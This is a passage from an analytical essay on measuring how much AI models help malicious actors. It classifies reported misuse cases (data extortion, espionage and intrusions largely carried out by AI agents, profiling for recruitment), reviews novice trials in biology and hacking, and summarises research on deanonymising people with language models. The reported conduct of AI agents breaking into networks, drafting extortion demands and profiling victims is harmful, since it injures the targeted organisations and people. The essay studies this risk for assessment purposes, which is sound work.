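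When two questions tie like this, the assessor can look at what the model provided. The main label should be profiling if it provided findings about a person, and scaling if it provided more copies of something the user already had. The dossiers are findings, so profiling comes first and scaling second. However, HarmAmp reserves profiling for intelligence that the user could not have derived alone, and this unit had been deriving it for years. On a strict reading, then, the case is scaling applied to profiles. Under either label, the assessor should measure how many hours the unit now needs to produce a dossier of the same quality.

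The two mechanisms are easier to tell apart in an operation against Uyghurs in Syria. The operator, who worked in Chinese, had used other tools to collect messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used the messages to build profiles and identify people who might be open to recruitment, for example because they were short of money or separated from their families. The operator, who did not speak Arabic, then tried to recruit some of them. According to Anthropic, Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in, although it declined several more extreme requests.

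This case involves both profiling and capability acquisition, because neither would have been enough alone. The operator needed profiling to find the right few people in an enormous pile of unsorted messages, and needed Arabic to talk to even one of them. Profiling is probably the main mechanism, because an interpreter is easier to hire than someone who can find those people, but this is a judgement and another assessor might rank the two the other way.

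The data-extortion case that Anthropic published in August 2025 involves at least two of the three mechanisms, and perhaps all three. One criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs on the user's computer, against at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped break into their networks and take data, then examined the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim might pay, and wrote demands to match, generally for between $75,000 and $500,000.

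Setting a ransom from a victim's own financial accounts is profiling, and repeating the attack 17 times in a month is scaling. Scaling looks like the main mechanism, because a gang of equally skilled people could have done most of the work without the model. It is less clear whether the criminal also gained a capability. Anthropic calls the model "both a technical consultant and active operator", and a consultant supplies knowledge. But the criminal had also given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some earlier experience.

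### When an agent does the work

In the extortion case, the model also carried out much of the attack and made decisions such as which data to take. AI developers call a model an agent when it can use tools to act over many steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. HarmAmp doesn't cover agentic tool use, which Guo and colleagues list among the benchmark's limitations, along with images and work that continues across sessions. They ran an extra test with scenarios from AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for agents, but they converted the tasks into the same kind of step-by-step plan they use for conversations.

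The best-known agent case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and targeted about 30 organisations, and that Claude executed 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently. This is a case of operational scaling, because a state-sponsored group can presumably find experts, so the model mainly saved it labour.

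The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the model's share of the work, not a measure of uplift. If the group was limited only by its members' working hours, and the model's share of the work would have taken up the same share of their time, the same people could handle five to ten times as many targets with the model. If the group would otherwise have put more people on the job, the model saved it money, and it might have attacked the same 30 organisations anyway.

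Agents can also supply knowledge without teaching it to the user. Anthropic describes several operators whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one intrusion, agents did nearly all the work and collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic adds that people who work this way often may not understand the systems they are attacking, because they set a goal and leave the details to the model. Such a person would need both expertise and labor to get far, and the agent supplies both.

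In each of these cases, a staff of experts working for the same person would have made the agent unnecessary. This suggests that the agent supplies a combination of knowledge, analysis and labour in a new way. There is still a reasonable case for calling this a fourth mechanism. The user learns nothing and contributes little, so it's a stretch to say that the assistant has made the user more capable, and the agent may make choices that the user never thought about.

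For now, it seems better to keep the three labels and record separately who carried out the work. Anthropic's findings support this. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and reports that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Even in the more automated operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

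| Case | Main mechanism | Second mechanism | Who carried out the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller | Capability acquisition | None clear | The model generated the code and the user sold it |
| North Korean remote workers | Capability acquisition | None clear | The users, with constant help |
| Data extortion | Operational scaling | Targeted profiling | Largely the model |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Operational scaling | None clear | The model, for 80 to 90 per cent |
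| Kenyan tweets | Operational scaling | None clear | The model wrote for the user |
| Dating apps | Operational scaling | None clear | The model, with hired people for video calls |
| Dossiers on religious figures | Targeted profiling | Operational scaling | The model, under one operator |
| Recruitment of Uyghurs | Targeted profiling | Capability acquisition | The user, with the model translating |
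| Suspected ShinyHunters intrusion | Operational scaling | Capability acquisition | Almost entirely agents |

#### Google DeepMind's division

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks into capability uplift, throughput uplift and novel risks from autonomous systems. Capability uplift, which means better skills and more people able to launch sophisticated attacks, is close to capability acquisition. Throughput uplift, which means more attacks or faster ones, is close to operational scaling, but it also includes speeding up a single attack without increasing the number of attacks.

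Their scheme has no category for profiling. Automated reconnaissance and social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access, appear under autonomous systems. That category poorly fits the operator in Syria, who profiled people with an ordinary assistant and recruited them personally. Elsewhere in the framework, reconnaissance is the first of seven stages in an attack. The researchers ask how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat on a larger scale. The stages are useful for breaking a cyberattack into steps before asking the three questions about each, and they would help an assessor notice profiling that the three risk categories obscure.

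Rodriguez and colleagues also concluded that, in early 2025, AI was giving attackers more speed, scale and throughput but was not yet enabling disruptive change. They examined over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, and used them to design 50 new challenges. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50, but none of the 12 hardest. The catalogue includes only attempts that Google noticed, a limitation it shares with Anthropic's reports. The challenges tested the model alone, so they didn't measure what a person gains from using it. That model is also now far behind the best ones.

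By September 2026, Anthropic was claiming much more. It wrote that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which is a claim about capability acquisition, but much of its evidence is about labour. It found no operation that depended on an entirely novel technique, and it said the economics of attacks had changed because models now do the reconnaissance, tool-building and data processing that used to take a team. It defined uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. At least speed and scale are mostly matters of production capacity.

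One of Anthropic's main examples is a French-speaking activist who, working alone, targeted 42 political and related organisations and breached at least 14. The activist also used AI agents to build a search engine for tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data, so that anyone could look up people connected with a political movement. Anthropic presents the case as AI closing a capability gap. That may be right, but a skilled programmer who used AI to save months of work could have left similar evidence. To distinguish the two, we would need to know what the activist could do before using the model, which a record of the conversations can't reliably show.

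## Measuring help with missing knowledge and skill

Researchers can't tell whether an assistant gave someone a new ability without knowing what that person could do before, and records of real misuse rarely show this. Novice trials avoid the problem by recruiting people who lack a skill, giving some of them a model, and comparing how many in each group can do the task. Two such trials appeared in February 2026, both about biology and both using models from 2025 or earlier. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes them as the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI's biological risk by experiment.

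Two studies seem to disagree about how much models help novices with biology. Zhang and colleagues, at the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that novices solved biology problems on a computer far more accurately with models than with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues, at the research group Active Site, found no significant difference in how many novices completed a series of laboratory tasks.

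### How a novice trial works

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, including the people who later went without them, so the course couldn't explain a difference between the groups. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more able or determined than those who don't.

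Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together modelled a viral reverse genetics workflow, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The trial therefore tested whether novices could find out what to do as well as carry it out.

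The participants knew whether they had a model, but the people who assessed their work didn't. Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples. After the trial had ended, the researchers lowered the success threshold for one task because they decided the original was unrealistic with the materials supplied. They didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't have picked a threshold that favoured one of them. They had also registered their main outcome in advance, and their main analysis included the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Dropping them could have distorted the comparison if having a model affects who gives up.

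Zhang and colleagues' trial was smaller and entirely on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience worked on long coding tasks, usually one each, and had models either throughout or not at all. Those with models could use several at once and compare the answers, as a real attacker might. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

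Testing the same ten people repeatedly is an efficient way to collect many answers, but the sample still has only ten people. The results for the written questions are therefore better evidence of how models help across many questions than of how they help many novices.

### Large gains on the computer

Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from about 5 to just over 17 per cent, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

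The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories, the average score was 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without. On a test about human pathogens, the average was 41.3 per cent with models and 10.4 per cent without. Both tests give credit only for identifying every correct statement in a list, which makes low scores likely and large ratios easier to reach. But the novices with models also scored higher when the researchers gave partial credit, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the gain.

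Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the virology test, experts who could use the internet but not language models averaged 22.2 per cent. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could keep working and the researchers recorded their progress every half hour. A fair test of whether a model makes a novice as good as an expert would give both the same time. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups of novices.

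The exception among the eight was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53.4 per cent with models and 58.2 per cent without. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. They suspect that novices therefore had to interpret a document rather than find the right literature, so the models could add much less. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this one result can't confirm the explanation.

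The models in this trial had their safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The figure comes partly from an automated reading of what participants wrote, and some may have run into refusals without mentioning them. This and several other percentages in the study also fit counts out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once. Still, the safeguards didn't prevent a large gain in accuracy.

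### Small or uncertain gains in the laboratory

Before Hong and colleagues' trial, there was good reason to expect a large effect. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, recalls in an essay for the AI testing organisation METR (2026) that OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core sequence of three tasks without models and 27 per cent with them.

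Only 9 of the 153 participants completed it. Five were in the group with only the internet (6.6 per cent of that group), and four were in the group with models (5.2 per cent). One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost identical. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

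The trial had too few successes to show that models gave no uplift on the core sequence, but it can rule out an effect as large as people had predicted. Only 4 of 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate with these models is unlikely to be above about 13 per cent, less than half the forecast. Righetti writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, which seems reasonable.

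Results on individual tasks looked more favourable to the models. In cell culture (growing living cells outside the body), 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent without. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test was one-sided, meaning it checked only for an improvement, which makes it easier to pass than the more common two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. Analysing only the people who stayed can introduce bias, but the two groups lost nearly equal numbers, 13 and 12. Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

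The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives probabilities for the size of the effect. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of some benefit was 85.5 per cent. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still probably the best single summary of the trial. It suggests that a modest benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

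The researchers also divided the tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps. The steps depend on each other, which makes this weaker evidence than the same result across independent steps. Nobody can reach the fourth step of a task without passing the third, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, gives the tally as 16 of 17, so the figure depends on what is counted. The more cautious analysis gave a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

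### Why the two trials differ

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to put into writing. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice has to recognise them under a microscope. The trial provides some support for this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because videos show how to move your hands.

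However, tacit knowledge can't fully explain the results. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the people without models managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. The models failed more clearly on a task that depended heavily on written information. Participants had to work out which genetic sequences and materials they needed, and the models often got these wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as people without models.

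This second problem is a limit of the models, and newer models may not have it. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised in biology that make fewer errors of this kind. If wrong answers were the main obstacle for participants, the same trial with today's models could give a noticeably different result. Better answers would help less if the main obstacle was poor manual skill.

A shortage of successes also explains some of the gap, but only some. The control groups in both trials succeeded only about 5 to 7 per cent of the time on the main measure. Zhang and colleagues could still detect an effect because it was large and participants answered many questions. In the laboratory, each person contributed one success or failure to the main outcome after eight weeks of work. That trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but a benefit as large as the one in the computer-based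 trial should have been visible in the individual tasks.

People may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. But participants who used models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more pictures. These comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from heavier use, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which could hide a benefit.

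The evidence of poor use is stronger in the computer trial, because the models could also do those tasks alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices with models scored only 25.3 per cent. Participants who accepted more of the models' suggestions tended to score higher. Most participants (83.1 per cent) tried to check the models' answers, but a novice who does this may replace a right answer with a wrong one. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult short-answer questions, novices with models did better than the best model alone, scoring 27.8 per cent against 21.1 per cent.

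Novices still should not simply trust the model, because a wrong answer in the laboratory could waste days of work. Even on the computer, novices with models were right only about 45 per cent of the time when they said they were completely certain. Novices often can't tell good advice from bad, and a model that is usually right reduces their need for this skill but does not give it to them.

The word "novice" also covers different people in the two trials. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants were studying or had studied a biological science, though few had done much laboratory work. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants were novices in biology but had experience in testing language models or writing instructions for them, which probably raised their scores. An assessor applying either result to a particular kind of attacker should check experience in both biology and AI.

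Together, the trials suggest that 2025 models helped beginners a good deal with finding and working out answers, but much less, if at all, with using those answers to complete laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reaches a similar conclusion. A high score on a written test should therefore not be taken to mean a high probability of success in the laboratory.

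### Earlier and later trials

The first well-known studies found that language models gave users little help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarises two from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating biological threats and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant gain compared with the internet alone. The research institute RAND asked teams to plan attacks with and without a language model and found no significant difference in the plans' viability. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much.

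By July 2025, few companies had published trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, whose study of GPT-4 was by then over a year old. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

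Such a trial is much closer to the computer study than to the laboratory study. A good plan may get a high grade and still fail, and with 8 to 10 people per group, one unusually able participant can shift the average considerably. Having outsiders grade the plans can reduce bias, but it doesn't address either problem.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers chemistry and biology among other fields, reports stronger laboratory results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* summarises the findings. With models, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible procedures for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. The institute also said that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a language model.

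The finding about written procedures fits well with Zhang and colleagues' results. The finding about laboratory work is harder to interpret because the statement about novices gives no success rate for people without a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the control group succeeded at a task that experts had considered difficult for beginners. Without that group for comparison, the 68.8 per cent success rate among people with models would have looked like impressive evidence of uplift.

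Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices with a model released in 2026. Righetti explains in his essay why such trials lag behind new models. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

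Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run before every release. This would work for a model that a company can still restrict if a trial reveals a problem. For a model that anyone can download, the results would come too late to change the decision to release it. It would help to have safeguards ready before the results arrive, as he also recommends, because building them takes months.

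### Thin evidence in cybersecurity

Hacking seems easier to study in novice trials than biology because the work happens on a computer, success is easy to score, and researchers can use harmless targets. Many researchers use capture-the-flag competitions, in which players look for a secret string of text, the flag, hidden in deliberately vulnerable software. But most studies give these puzzles to models working alone, and the studies that include people don't randomly assign novices to work with or without a model.

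Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one student who had never entered a hacking competition for almost a year. She solved four of five puzzles from an Austrian competition using a system that lets language models plan an attack and operate security tools. The researchers compared her with 29 people who had attempted the same puzzles and answered an online survey.

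Her experience and other people's results make her success less surprising. For three of the four puzzles she solved, 89 to 100 per cent of the survey respondents who attempted them had also succeeded. One of these took her seven hours, while respondents averaged under two. But the puzzle rated hardest took her four hours, less than the respondents' average, although only a handful of people had reported on it. She also had about six years of professional experience in running computer systems, and she was one of the study's two researchers. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge most of these limits and don't claim statistical significance. The study shows that someone with related skills can enter the field with a model's help, but not how far she would have got without it.

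In a larger study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition. All of them could use an AI assistant. Among those who said they knew little about security but had plenty of experience with AI, 64 per cent reached intermediate or high scores. Among those with little experience of either, 85 per cent solved at most one puzzle.

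Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for missing expertise. They may be right, but they measured that skill by how many security puzzles people said they had already solved with AI, and someone who has solved more than five is no longer a complete beginner at security. The 64 per cent is probably 7 people out of 11. Without a control group, the study can't separate the effect of the assistant from that of earlier practice or determination.

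The records of what participants typed show that most pasted in the whole puzzle and asked for a solution, although they had said beforehand that they would work with the assistant step by step. Those with more AI experience succeeded in 62 per cent of their exchanges, compared with 27 per cent for those with less. Some beginners kept asking for a new answer in the hope that one would work, which succeeded even less often. One participant who knew nothing about security did well by asking the assistant to explain things and then using each explanation in the next request. That person later said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

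The researchers also ran AI agents on the same puzzles, using the models available to participants. The best agent cost about $95 to run and earned 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, which would have placed it second. As in the computer-based biology trial, participants often limited what the models achieved. A trial in which novices chat with a model may therefore understate what they could achieve by letting an agent do the work, even if they would learn less.

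A better design already exists in research on defence. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each software developer repairs four vulnerable programs, two by hand and two with a language model. They have 30 minutes per program and can search the web in both conditions. Some developers repair a given program by hand and others repair it with the model, so an easy program doesn't favour either condition. The developers have to find the flaw before they can fix it, and attackers need that skill too. Researchers could use the same design with real beginners and competition puzzles to measure uplift in hacking at modest cost.

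### Novices and trained people

We can't infer much about uplift for people with training from uplift for novices. A novice may gain a great deal and still fail, while a specialist may gain only the one thing they lacked, which could be enough. Specialists can also ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference is one reason why models do well on tests that experts wrote but gave beginners limited help in the laboratory.

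The available figures weakly suggest that trained people do benefit. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between them is only suggestive. In Anthropic's 2025 virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5, participants with doctoral-level training scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. They wrote procedures but did not carry them out, and the ratio depends on how the graders set up their scale.

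Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026. According to *Section 2*, a digest of the company's safety report, participants who used it made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their procedures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. None of the participants using Mythos Preview produced a complete procedure. Participants made fewer errors with the older Opus model than with its successor, which suggests that differences of about one error may reflect who was tested rather than which model they used. The improvement with Mythos Preview is larger, but it should be read with the same caution.

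The companies' overall judgements now depend on who the user is. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is not for general release. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. For the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considered the uplift limited for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. Anthropic based these judgements on many kinds of evidence rather than a single trial.

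Measuring what trained people gain requires a different kind of trial. If most specialists can already do the task, their success rate has little room to rise, so researchers need to measure time, quality or the number of approaches tried. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that agents let experts test and improve far more designs than before. A trial that measured only whether the experts succeeded would miss this gain, which is partly operational scaling.

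Righetti adds that teams of experts are hard to recruit and that novel research has no agreed standard of success. Trials with experts also need stricter supervision, because testing whether a model helps them design something dangerous could produce a dangerous design. He thinks researchers should start piloting such trials now. That seems right, because a model will probably first make the difference between failure and success for people who need only a little help.

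Many people also fall between novices and specialists. They are highly trained in one field but novices at the task in front of them, like a chemist who knows nothing about programming or a programmer who knows nothing about biology. Assessors should therefore describe what a person can do at each stage of the work instead of placing them in one category.

### Whether information is the bottleneck

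Critics of uplift research often object that a lack of information rarely stops people from causing serious harm. They argue that much of the information is already public, and that most would-be attackers lack practical skill, materials, money, reliable helpers or the determination to continue. If so, a better source of information would make little difference.

The laboratory trial supports part of this objection. Its participants had unlimited access to information and a well-stocked laboratory, yet 94 per cent still failed to complete the core sequence. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining the materials and setting up the laboratory. Scale AI likewise notes of its own study that people would still have to turn the knowledge into action. Forecasters seem to agree that laboratory skill is only one obstacle. Those surveyed in the Forecasting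 Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans.

However, an assistant can look at someone's failed attempt and suggest what went wrong, which a library can't do, and the objection overlooks this difference. Zhang and colleagues estimated that access to models increased the share of answers in which a participant corrected a major error by 37 percentage points. The interval was wide, from about 6 to 67 points, and another model classified the answers. Still, the result suggests that models helped more by correcting mistakes than by explaining concepts, although participants more often rated explanations as useful. In the laboratory, more people with models than without them got started, which suggests that not knowing where to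 begin was an obstacle for some of those without them.

People also lack different things. Someone with a laboratory and good technique may need only instructions, but even perfect instructions won't get a person far without a laboratory. The assessor can use the list of what a particular attacker already has to identify the missing parts, then run a trial to test whether the model supplies any of them. If it supplies one of four missing parts, the assessor should record that gain without treating it as success at the whole task.

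The objection is weakest where the harmful product is text or code. A novice who gets working malware from an assistant has no further bench work to do, though he still needs a way into someone's computer. An assistant can also directly help a beginner at fraud write messages, keep a conversation going and respond when a victim becomes suspicious. Fraud therefore resembles the computer tasks more than the laboratory ones, at least until the beginner has to collect the money.

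## Measuring help with profiling a target

A novice trial can't measure how an assistant helps the woman who has collected the retired man's posts, because it tests whether people learn to run a fraud and she already knows how. The assistant gives her a better understanding of one person, and an assessor has to ask two questions about that help. The first is how well a model can infer facts about people or work out who they are, compared with an investigator who has the same material. The second is whether the resulting profile makes the later attack more effective. The evidence is fairly strong on the first question but weaker on the second, where some of the best-known figures overstate the improvement.

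### How harmless facts become harmful

Reading the woman's file closely could do harm even though everything in it was already public. Suppose the man has posted about his wife's funeral, his daughter's move abroad and his trouble with his bank's new app. Together, these posts show that he probably lives alone, finds online banking confusing and has nobody nearby to ask, though each is harmless by itself.

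The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the gathering of scattered facts about a person "aggregation". In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), he argued that such facts reveal little one at a time but form a portrait together. People choose what to disclose piece by piece and don't expect anyone to assemble the pieces. A profile defeats that expectation and gives its owner power over the person. Solove added that a profile can also mislead, because facts lose their context in a file.

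The US Supreme Court had relied on a similar idea in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a man whose family business allegedly had ties to organised crime. Much of the information in such a record was already public in the files of local courts and police stations, but the Court still let the FBI withhold it. The Court saw a great difference between records that a diligent searcher might find around the country and a single computerised summary, and held that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records. On this view, the effort of searching protects people, and a tool that removes the effort takes away that protection even if it reveals no secrets.

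The ruling interpreted a law about access to government files, so it doesn't forbid compiling a stranger's posts. Compiling them isn't always wrong either, since biographers and investigative reporters do it. The journalists in the case wanted the record because the man's company had reportedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. An assessor therefore can't treat every profile as harmful and has to consider what the user wants it for.

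Combining facts about someone can also reveal who they are. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite an older finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87 per cent of Americans. Thousands of people share each of these facts, but very few share all three. Even so, most people who post under invented names have stayed anonymous, because identifying them meant reading their posts and following up the clues by hand, which investigators did only for valuable targets. Lermen and colleagues claim that language models have ended this practical obscurity.

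### How well models infer and identify

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first thorough test of inference, asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and location, from 520 public Reddit profiles. One writer had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The best results reached about 85 per cent accuracy on the first guess and 95 per cent within three. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

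The 85 per cent figure measures agreement with human labels, which may be wrong. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles themselves and did not ask the writers whether the labels were right. They could also see which forums the comments came from and search the web for hard cases, while the models had only the text. More than a quarter of the labels concerned the writer's sex, which random guessing would get right about half the time. The test shows that a model could do in minutes roughly what careful readers did in days. A test of this kind can't show that models infer more than careful readers do, because any disagreement with the readers counts as an error.

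#### Naming the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues tested a harder task and had more reliable answers to check the results against. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their pages on the professional network LinkedIn. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user based on their posts. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong person in 25, and made no guess in nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

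Two measures describe this result. Precision is the share of claimed matches that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90 per cent. Recall is the share of all true matches that the agent finds, here 226 of 338, or 67 per cent. An agent can usually raise one by letting the other fall. If it claims a match only when nearly certain, it will make fewer mistakes but miss more people.

In a separate test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They compared a system built on language models with a classical method that matches lists of attributes such as employers and cities. At 99 per cent precision, the language-model system correctly identified 45.1 per cent of the people (about 445), and the classical method identified 0.1 per cent (about 1).

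That comparison makes the gain look larger than an attacker would experience, because the classical method was designed for structured data such as film ratings and is poorly suited to forum posts. A simpler search, which also used a language model but only measured how similar two profiles were, reached 4.4 per cent recall at 99 per cent precision and 26.3 per cent at 90 per cent precision. At 90 per cent precision, the full system reached about 54 per cent recall, only twice that of the simpler search. At 99 per cent precision, which an attacker who can't risk mistakes would need, its recall was ten times as high. An uplift ratio for identification therefore means little without the precision at which the researchers measured it.

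None of these baselines is an investigator, the realistic alternative for most profiling. Lermen and colleagues say that their agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, but they don't report timing anyone. They also don't claim that the agent is better than a skilled person. They think the models use the same clues that an investigator would recognise, but at a lower cost. If an investigator needed three hours at 40 dollars an hour, the agent would be 30 to 120 times cheaper per attempt. The agent probably is cheaper, but the three hours and the wage are assumptions. The researchers also acknowledge that the agent test can't separate the model's contribution from that of the search engine it used.

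A better study would give the same anonymised profiles to investigators and to the agent, and record how long each took to reach the same precision and recall. A third group could be investigators who use a model. They might catch some of the model's wrong guesses, and they resemble the woman with the posts more than an agent working alone does.

If models only save time, then whether they give a user a new ability depends on how many targets the user has. Someone with three free hours could have unmasked one account without help, but unmasking 10,000 at that rate would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. HarmAmp's definition of profiling requires intelligence that the user could not have derived alone, so it fits a user with 10,000 targets much better than a user with one.

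#### How much depends on the material

The Hacker News users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to hide other identifying details. Lermen and colleagues warn that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. For ethical reasons, they didn't try to unmask anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was hiding their identity.

Their test closest to a realistic case used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seemed to correctly identify nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, and it got two wrong. These numbers are uncertain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. Recall was about 27 per cent, well below the 67 per cent for Hacker News, although a scientist's research topic is an unusually distinctive clue.

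The amount of material also made a large difference. In another test, the researchers divided each Reddit user's film discussions into two sets and tried to match them. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3.1 per cent of users whose two sets had only one film in common and 48.1 per cent of those whose sets had ten or more. They also split users' general comments into two periods with a year's gap between them, and matched about a third of the users at 99 per cent precision.

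The claim that practical obscurity "no longer holds" is reasonable for people who have written a great deal under one name, especially about their work, but it is too broad to apply to everyone. Someone with only a handful of posts still has some protection, because a model has little to combine. A larger pool of candidates adds only limited protection. At 90 per cent precision, recall on the LinkedIn task fell from about 68 to 55 per cent when the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000. The researchers' extrapolation to a hundred million candidates gives a recall of 27 per cent, although that is far beyond anything they tested.

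### When most people can't be identified

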